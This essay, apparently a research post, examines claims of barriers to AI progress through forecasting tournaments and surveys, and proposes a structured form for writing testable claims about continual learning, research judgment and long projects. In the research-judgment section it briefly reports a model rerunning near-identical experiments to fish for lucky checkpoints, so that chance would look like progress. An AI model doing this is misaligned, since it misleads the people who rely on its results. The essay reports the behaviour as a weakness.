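| Yes, fairly directly | 7 | grammar, reading comprehension, mathematical reasoning, answering questions about images |
| Only once someone picks a task, a unit or a threshold | 21 | common sense, learning from little data, continual learning |
| No, because it mainly concerns what goes on inside the system | 6 | variable binding, concept formation, conscious perception |

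Claimed barriers that could be tested directly have held up poorly. Grammar meant constructing and breaking down sentences according to the rules, which chatbots do routinely. Mathematical reasoning meant finding proofs and following deductions, and AI now finds proofs that had eluded mathematicians for decades. Reading comprehension meant following the themes and characters of long texts, and models soon scored better on this than most forecasters expected.

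Claims about continual learning, the ability to keep learning as new data arrives, are much harder to judge true or false. A released language model usually doesn't update its weights while it works, but it can save notes and read them later, as models did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The definition doesn't specify whether learning must change the network. Someone who thinks it must will say that the limitation is still there, while someone who only wants the system to improve from earlier experience may say that it has gone.

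Variable binding is the ability to attach a symbol to something a network has learned, so that the network can reuse it elsewhere. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) presented the lack of a suitable binding mechanism as a barrier that "precludes the emergence of the modular building blocks" needed for a compositional understanding of the world. It also acknowledged evidence that existing methods might reach human-level generalisation with enough scaling. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studied how the binding happens. Language models that write long working programs must also keep track of which value belongs to which variable. That counts against the 2020 claim if binding means keeping track of variables, but the definition doesn't rule out the reply that the models do this without real binding.

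Whether AI can have conscious perception, meaning first-person experience of the world, is as unresolved as it was in 2020. Nothing a model does would settle the question to everyone's satisfaction, for the same reasons that apply to Searle's argument about understanding.

In 2023 a reader commented online that AI had already overcome most of the barriers on Cremer's list, such as grammar. That was fair for the testable items but too strong for the whole list. Soon after the study came out, Gwern had complained that some of the interviews were already obsolete because they predated GPT-3. Cremer disagreed that a year of progress could clearly favor one side. She replied that nobody's position had depended on a few papers, and that worldviews which could not yet be falsified had played a role on both sides. If so, forecasters could learn from the interviews what experts believed, but had few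 ways to find out who was right.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried to connect the limitations to a forecast. They drew a map with arrows from each ability to the others it might make possible, and looked for the abilities with the most arrows leaving them. Progress on one of these would be an early warning. They suggested three: representations that allow variable binding, a flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that aren't visible in a scene, such as someone's intentions.

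The map was an advance because few people who make barrier claims say what else would follow if the barrier fell. But its proposed canaries are among the hardest items on the list to test. On the map, variable binding underpins grammar and mathematical reasoning. Both have arrived, but nobody can point to the moment when binding did, so it could not serve as a warning. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves as an illustration, called it far from definitive, and said that only tracking its predictions would show how accurate the method is.

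### How forecasters did on dated questions

Forecasting tournaments avoid vague claims by giving every question written resolution criteria and asking for probabilities. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some of them experts in the relevant field and others superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). Its AI questions included scores on the MATH problems, on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects) and on QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

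| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, as had the forecasters Steinhardt paid to predict MATH scores. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes weren't independent, because language models improving faster than expected explains all four. The evidence therefore favours the experts' view of AI by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the four ratios, and perhaps by not much more than the strongest single result does.

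The experts also had little or no advantage across all 38 questions that have resolved so far, which cover climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result should still worry anyone who claims there is a barrier to AI progress, because that person is usually predicting that a trend will slow. Assuming no change would have been badly wrong on the AI benchmarks, though.

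The tournament's organisers had hoped to learn whose long-run views to trust more, but they found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about risks to humanity by 2100. Someone who correctly predicted the MATH scores may therefore have no special insight into whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Surveys of AI researchers give less reason for pessimism about forecasting. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach a series of narrow milestones. Levermore (2023) judged that their answers implied AI would reach 9 of these by early 2023, and that it had reached 10. Similar totals could hide mistakes about which milestones were reached, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the milestone was reached and 0 if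 it wasn't. A perfect score is 0. The researchers' median forecasts scored 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 someone would get by always answering 50%.

Levermore then checked whether the researchers had been too cautious or too bold. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had put every milestone later by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 if they had put every milestone sooner by the same factor, so there was no general bias that a simple correction would have removed. But the wording of the milestones left room for doubt about whether AI had met them. According to a note on the version posted by Rethink Priorities, Levermore changed his mind about two of them, one of which concerned the game StarCraft, and the score moved from 0.19 to 0.21, a large change compared with the distance to 0.25.

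AI Impacts repeated the exercise in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model. Coding agents can probably do both already. Reaching one or two milestones early doesn't show that a 50% forecast was wrong, so the whole list needs to be scored in 2028.

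More recent forecasts have been closer on benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group's combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI revenue growth, and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that the survey helps track one view of the future, in which AI speeds up its own development by automating AI research. This makes its questions easier to connect to a larger forecast than a random set of benchmarks would be.

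The superforecasters seem to have changed their minds since 2022, or at least the newer group has different views. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected models to manage tasks of 3 to 4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark it runs, so later respondents may have had better evidence than earlier ones.

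### Looking for informative questions

Most forecasting research is about who predicts well. The Forecasting Research Institute has also studied which questions are worth predicting, using what it calls conditional trees. A conditional tree links a distant outcome to earlier events that would make it more or less likely, with a probability at each step.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewers first asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by some earlier date and would change this estimate a lot, and by how much. Staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions with written resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how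 either answer would change their own estimate of the extinction risk.

McCaslin and colleagues measured how good a question was by the expected information described above, as a share of each person's initial uncertainty. Using a share makes results comparable between people, because someone who is already nearly certain has few bits to gain. The team compared some of its questions with popular ones from two forecasting platforms.

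| Question | Where it came from | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, housing or the like | interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | interviews | 1.68% |
| A long-running bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test | platforms | 0.27% |
| Machines reach parity with human intelligence | platforms | 0.14% |

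Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. These forecasters expected to learn less from the bet on the Turing test, one of the most famous barriers in AI, than from company revenues. But they were forecasting extinction, and someone forecasting when AI will do most office work might well rank the questions differently.

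These numbers are also only what eight forecasters expected to learn, and the forecasters spent a minute or less on some of their answers. Nobody will know whether the results change their minds as much as they predicted until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

An event can also be evidence for the opposite of what its author intended. The experts thought that AI cutting people off from money or voting would be a sign of higher extinction risk. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary replied that such a shock might also lower the risk by frightening governments into acting. The institute answered that only four to six experts had rated each event. It added that in the adversarial collaboration, where a similar question involved many deaths or extensive damage, the worried group did expect the risk to fall afterwards. A small change in the event may therefore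 have changed whether people took it as a sign of higher or lower risk.

McCaslin and colleagues list two mistakes in their interviews that are also common in arguments about barriers. People tended to propose dramatic but improbable events, which carry little expected information for the reason shown above. The interviewers also asked how much an event would change someone's mind but not how likely that person thought it was, and without that probability nobody can tell whether the question is worth following.

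### Five kinds of claim

The table uses examples from earlier sections. Its last two columns separate what a result shows about the barrier from what it shows about AI's wider progress.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence about the barrier | Evidence about wider progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | Running a program is never enough for understanding | None, since any behaviour fits the claim | None |
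| A single failure | GPT-3 and the fatal grape juice | Little, because a later model will probably succeed whether or not the barrier is real | Little |
| A benchmark threshold | Human-level scores on Winograd schemas | Substantial, if people agree beforehand on how probable a pass is without the ability | Depends on whether the ability brings others with it |
| A calculated limit | 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH | Substantial, because people can see which assumption failed | Substantial if other forecasts rest on the same assumption |
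| A dated bet | Five correct pictures by June 2025 | Depends on how far apart the two sides' probabilities were | Often little, unless they chose the task for this purpose |

A good claim can belong to several of these kinds. LeCun's example of the object on a moving table described a single failure, like the grape juice example, but he also gave a cause for it. When models got the example right, that cast doubt on every other claim that relied on the same cause.

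Calculated limits have a similar advantage because the assumptions are part of the calculation. When MATH scores rose far above the trend line, people could see which assumption to drop. A forecaster who had heard only that models were "bad at mathematics" would have learned that the claim was wrong, but not what to expect next.

Dated bets are the easiest claims to score, but that doesn't make them the most informative. Vitor could lose the bet on five pictures and still reasonably keep his explanation. Odds help because they show how strongly each side expects to win. That makes Cotra's predictions at 80% and 20% more useful than a bare list of tasks, although they test her judgment about AI in general and not any particular barrier.

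### The claims people remember

Most of the famous barrier claims that can be tested have been wrong, partly because AI has improved quickly and partly because of selection. An AI success makes news and brings the old claim back into circulation, but there is little to write about when someone correctly predicts that AI won't do something by a certain date.

The effect can be large. Suppose people make 100 dated barrier claims, of which 60 turn out right and 40 wrong. If writers later mention 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, readers will hear about 32 failures and 6 successes, and will conclude that such claims are wrong 84% of the time instead of 40%. Untestable claims add to the distortion because they can never be counted as failures. "No machine can truly understand" may seem more reliable than "no machine will beat the world chess champion", but only because nobody can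 test it.

Optimists suffer from the same effect. Muehlhauser found that people often exaggerate the hype in famous forecasts from the early years of AI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and crediting the robot it described with abilities it didn't have. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve moving over rough terrain and handling objects.

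A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the field thought. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The largest group, which is rarely quoted, therefore did not expect human-level machines before 2022.

Lists written before the results were known, such as the 2016 survey's milestones, protect best against this kind of selection because they include claims that nobody would have looked for afterwards.

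## How to write a barrier claim that can fail

Writing claims down early stops people from remembering only the convenient ones, but people still need to be able to tell whether a claim came true. Many disputes in the earlier cases arose because a claim left something out, such as which systems counted or how well people do on the same task. The form below has a field for each common omission. Optimists can also use it to predict that AI will do something by a certain date.

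| Field | What to write | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The kind of model, and whether it may use tools, notes or other models | Dreyfus wrote "digital computer", and readers still disagree about which ones he meant |
| Ability | Something an observer can see the system do | Each side keeps its own definition of "understanding" |
| Fresh test items | Who writes them, when, and how they stay out of training data | A pass may come from memory |
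| Elicitation and budget | Prompts, tools, attempts, time and money | A failure may come from a poor set-up |
| Human comparison | Which people take the test, and under what conditions | Critics compare the machine with an imaginary person |
| Threshold | A score, and the number of runs behind it | Nobody could say when chess programs became "decent" |
| Date | The day on which the claim passes or fails | "Never" can't come true, and "one day" can't fail |
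| Judge | A named person or panel, and what they may decide | Alexander graded his own pictures too generously |
| Probabilities | The chance of a pass if the barrier is real, and if it isn't | Nobody knows how much the result should count |
| Conceded assumptions | The excuses that each side gives up in advance | Either side can blame the test for any result |
| Conclusions | What each side will believe after a pass and after a failure | The loser decides afterwards that the test was unimportant |

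The conclusions have to agree with the probabilities. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure of a barrier, and thinks a system has a 5% chance of passing the test if the barrier is real and a 50% chance if it isn't. A pass should lower the sceptic's belief to 29%, and a failure should raise it to 88%. If the sceptic writes "I would still be about 80% sure" under conclusions, one of the numbers is wrong, and the sceptic should find that out before the test.

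A barrier claim often needs a second threshold, so that the result is still somewhat informative if AI easily passes the first. Cotra's pairing of an 80% task with a 20% task shows how to add one.

People were still making the next three claims in 2026. The dates, budgets and probabilities in the completed forms are invented to show the wording.

### Models cannot keep learning after training

Critics say a released model stops learning, like an employee who forgets each day's work overnight, because its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, usually stay fixed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score for general intelligence that gives ten abilities 10% each. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, but both it and GPT-4 scored 0% for storing long-term memories. The sample questions for this ability ask for an address the user mentioned earlier in the day,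 or for a balance sheet in a format agreed that week.

A chatbot that saves notes could answer both. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, says that models use long prompts and outside storage "to fake persistence". As with continual learning on Cremer's list, the claim has to specify whether notes count. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has a useful notation for this. After an experience e, a learner can update its weights θ, its stored notes and skills s, or both:

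(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

"θ stays fixed" describes how companies run most of their products today, which they could change for commercial reasons. An employer cares more about whether updating s is enough for a system to learn a job. The claim that systems with fixed θ can't learn at all is already false, since *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with fixed weights that learned from feedback in their ordinary work. The agents' notes also helped other models.

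It is harder to measure how much they learn. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks, each with five linked assignments from one professional role, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. A system with a steady 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would score about the same, passing 46% of the assignments and completing 24% of the tasks. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the system failed to learn or learned enough to make up for harder assignments.

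A test of learning needs a control: the same model doing the same later tasks with its memory wiped. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), in which agents play unfamiliar games repeatedly, includes agents whose memory is erased between rounds. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses a "gain" score to separate learning from what a model could already do. In its tests, agents often failed to reuse what they had learned. Keeping earlier work in the prompt also beat software designed to manage memory, so some of the weakness may lie in that software.

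| Field | Completed form |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any model on sale with fixed weights, plus any memory software |
| Ability | Doing later assignments better because of earlier ones |
| Fresh test items | 30 new series of 20 office assignments, set in invented companies with their own rules |
| Elicitation and budget | The developer chooses the memory software; $1,000 a series; nobody edits the notes |
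| Human comparison | One group of office workers does each whole series, and another does only the last five assignments |
| Threshold | The model's gain on the last five is at least half of the people's gain |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | A testing organisation that both sides accept, whose graders don't know who did the work |
| Probabilities | A pass has a 15% chance if the barrier is real and 70% if it isn't |
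| Conceded assumptions | The sceptic accepts notes as learning; the optimist accepts that the series are a fair length |
| Conclusions | After a pass, the sceptic drops the claim for office work. After a failure, the optimist expects companies to take longer to replace staff |

The human comparison needs two groups because nobody can wipe a person's memory. The rules are invented to leave room for improvement, because a model that already scored 95% without memory could gain almost nothing from adding it.

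A sceptic who thinks that only changes to the weights count would need to state a different claim. It might well survive longer, but an employer would learn much less from it.

### Models lack research judgment

Research judgment, or "taste", includes choosing a problem, deciding which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI has it.

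*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. Epoch compared their methods with SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement once Epoch allowed for its slower training, or 35% on a generous reading. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, but its method still fell short of SDPO.

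*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem, so it typically needed less than half as much to reach the same score. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

Setting the two studies side by side under the form's headings shows how little they have in common.

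| | InnovationEval | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | 20 models, with Claude Opus 5.5 the best |
| Ability | Inventing a training method and making it work | Choosing and interpreting experiments on a set problem |
| Number of problems | 1 | 8 |
| Who writes the code | The model | The same coding agent for every model and person |
| Computing time | 3,000 GPU-hours | 40 GPU-hours |
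| Human standard | A published method that worked | The best of at least two experts with the same budget |

The human standard probably matters most. People try many ideas, and the ones that work are more likely to become papers. Epoch didn't ask a fresh team of experts to find something as good as SDPO from the same starting point, so we don't know how often they would manage it. TasteVal's experts combined known components in 72% of their final submissions, changed the structure of a component in 8%, and tuned a standard recipe in the rest. Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented component in any of the experts' submissions, or in the 540 model submissions they classified. So the two results are compatible, because Opus 5.5 can beat experts at getting more out of known ideas while other models fail to match one successful new idea.

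Coding may explain some of the difference too. The models that already knew about SDPO still couldn't match it, which suggests they had trouble carrying out the idea. TasteVal largely removes this problem by giving the coding to a separate agent. On its smaller problems, though, Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote the code itself.

In both studies, the models handled luck in experimental results poorly. Fable 5 reran nearly identical experiments "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so that luck would look like progress. In TasteVal, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much of the result was luck, whereas the strongest human researchers measured that first. A narrow, testable claim about judgment could start from this weakness.

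Real research also rarely comes with a ready-made score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop could be due to chance because there were only four problems, and the experts had been able to see the scores. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports another test in which agents have to develop their own measures of success, and all five models fell short of the target.

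Neither main study tests how well a model chooses problems worth solving, which is difficult to judge. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of research proposals by asking safety researchers to pick the better proposal in each pair. At first, their agreement with other researchers was close to chance. After discussion and the removal of doubtful cases, Anthropic estimated that researchers would agree with the final answers 77% of the time. When experts agree so little, it is hard to claim that a model lacks their judgment, so the form below leaves out the choice of problem.

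| Field | Completed form |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any model or team of models whose training data ends before the papers appear |
| Ability | Finding a better method for a set problem in machine learning |
| Fresh test items | The central questions of ten unpublished papers |
| Elicitation and budget | 3,000 GPU-hours a question, three attempts, no internet |
| Human comparison | Two expert teams a question, with the same computing time and no knowledge of the paper |
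| Threshold | The models' median improvement equals the teams' on at least five of the ten questions |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | Outside researchers, who rerun every claimed improvement without knowing who made it |
| Probabilities | A pass has a 5% chance if the barrier is real and 50% if it isn't |
| Conceded assumptions | The sceptic accepts new combinations of known ideas; the optimist accepts that faulty code is a failure |
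| Conclusions | After a pass, the sceptic limits the claim to choosing problems. After a failure, the optimist stops citing TasteVal as evidence that AI can do research alone |

Using unpublished papers avoids the problem that spoiled Epoch's test for the newer models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses two case studies of this kind, in which the papers' own authors graded the agents. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Authors know the question best, but they may favour their own answer, which is a reason to let outsiders make the final decision.

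### Models cannot be relied on through long projects

Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* (March 2025) that language models would become very useful tools but not independent workers. Ruthenis argued that they can't stay on target once a task grows more complex than the patterns they have memorised. The post is more specific than most, and enough time has passed to check some of it.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
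|---|---|
| Models will mostly likely "beat" FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, but it may take years | Impossible to score, because it gives no threshold and allows both outcomes |
| GPT-5 will be a smaller step from GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 was from GPT-4 | Disputed, because "GPT-5" turned out to be a different kind of model |
| Reports of AI producing innovations by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
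| Rival views will have lost their plausibility by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| No broadly capable agents or autonomous "10x engineers" from current methods by the 2030s | Open |

The GPT-5 prediction shows why the first field matters. Ruthenis was arguing about the returns from ever larger pretraining runs, but already expected OpenAI to use the name GPT-5 for a combination of its existing products. After the release, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps, a judgment both sides could cite as support.

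If anything, rival views became more popular. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

Ruthenis conceded in advance that if AI solved mathematics, this "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". AI has since refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, among other things, but it is unclear whether that amounts to solving mathematics, so the concession needed a threshold too.

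The main claim, about long tasks, is still unresolved. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled human. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in *A Bear Case* that models seemed as bad at staying on target as in the days of GPT-3.5. But a 50% success rate is too low to rely on, and Ruthenis had already objected that METR's tasks were cleaner than real work.

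Later data partly support this objection. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark overstated the length of task that AI completes with 80% success, by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, not the benchmark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models real tasks from their own workplace, and the best two met 65% of the requirements on average. An earlier attempt at similar work had failed on every task, so this is fast progress, but a report that meets two thirds of its requirements may still be useless to the person who asked for it.

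Other impressive results hardly bear on the claim. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. Ruthenis also expected models to be good tools, so we would expect a result like this whether or not the claim is true.

| Field | Completed form |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any agent, or team of agents, that the public can buy |
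| Ability | Finishing a project that takes a skilled freelancer about a month |
| Fresh test items | 50 computer-based jobs, drawn at random from those that clients post after the agent's release |
| Elicitation and budget | No more than the freelancer's fee; clients answer questions but don't fix the work |
| Human comparison | Freelancers do the same 50 jobs |
| Threshold | Clients accept at least 40 of the agent's projects, and no fewer than they accept from the freelancers |
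| Date | 31 December 2029 |
| Judge | The clients, who don't know which version is which, with a panel for disputes |
| Probabilities | A pass has a 10% chance if the barrier is real and 75% if it isn't |
| Conceded assumptions | The sceptic accepts that a month is long enough; the optimist accepts that vague instructions are part of the job |
| Conclusions | After a pass, the sceptic gives up "only tools". After a failure, the optimist stops treating benchmark task lengths as forecasts of real work |

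Fifty jobs is a small sample. An agent that would satisfy 80% of clients in the long run could easily get anywhere from 35 to 45 acceptances, so a result near the threshold is weaker evidence than one far from it.

### Tests that miss the point, and tests that become targets

A sceptic might object that these forms replace a deep claim with a shallow one. Someone who says that models lack judgment doesn't mean that they will lose to two expert teams on five of ten questions. This is the surrogate-task problem again, and no wording removes it completely. But the sceptic can still give each test partial weight. If one pass lowered belief in the barrier only from 90% to 80%, passes on five such tests of different kinds would lower it to about 14%, provided that the tests don't share a flaw.

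The opposite worry is that a precise test shows developers exactly what to train for. *Continual Learning Exam* makes its dataset public and suggests training models on it, so a high score next year will be hard to interpret. Jaffe and Sherburn kept their problems secret for this reason, but that prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes, which are common in benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

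A reasonable compromise is to publish the recipe and a few examples, show the full set only to the judge, and release everything after the date. Practice can be legitimate. If training on thousands of office assignments produces a model that can learn any office job, the barrier has been overcome. The judge can check this by adding an unannounced second set of related tasks.

Some sceptics refuse to name a test. One suggested a new board game, as complex as chess and explained only in words, at which a model short of general intelligence would do worse than the average beginner, but then declined to rely on it because nobody could say how different the game had to be from existing ones. That worry is fair, but ARC-AGI-3 addresses a similar one with a written rule for when two games are too much alike. When readers asked what would change Ruthenis's mind, one complained that the answers amounted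 to general AI having already arrived.

A sceptic who won't name a test for a claimed barrier can still hold the claim, but can't cite an AI system's latest mistake as evidence for it. A person's confidence in a claim before a test must equal the average of their confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if no success would lower the sceptic's confidence, no failure can raise it.

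### Designing the test with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and commit to it before they see the results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the practice as an alternative to angry exchanges of papers. It suits barrier claims because each side is good at spotting the other's loopholes. It might go like this:

1. Each side writes down a result that would surprise it.
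2. They draft a test on which their probabilities are far apart.
3. The sceptic looks for ways to pass without the ability, and the optimist looks for ways to fail despite having it.
4. They fix what they can and list the rest as conceded assumptions.
5. Someone else runs the test, and both sides publish the conclusions they wrote beforehand.

The dispute over research judgment would be a good subject for a joint test. Epoch AI and the TasteVal team could run the same models on the same problems, and have experts attempt Epoch's task as well. TasteVal's human attempts cost $9,123 each on average, against $282 for Opus 5.5, so 24 human attempts would cost about $219,000. That expense is probably why so many tests rely on a published result or include no human comparison.

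Partial versions already exist. Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks that Marcus criticises, are both co-authors of *A Definition of AGI*. They agreed on what to measure, which is the hardest part, but the definition has no date or probabilities, so neither of them can be proved wrong. In the discussion under *A Bear Case*, a reader proposed testing models on new games, freelance jobs and a remote university degree. A METR researcher replied that he would very much like to measure the first two.

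Collaboration can also fail to produce a test. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk found that the two camps' main cruxes were mostly not about AI capabilities. If both sides give similar probabilities for every test either can think of, they don't disagree about what AI will do by the tests' deadline, and someone forecasting AI capabilities for that date can use either side's numbers.
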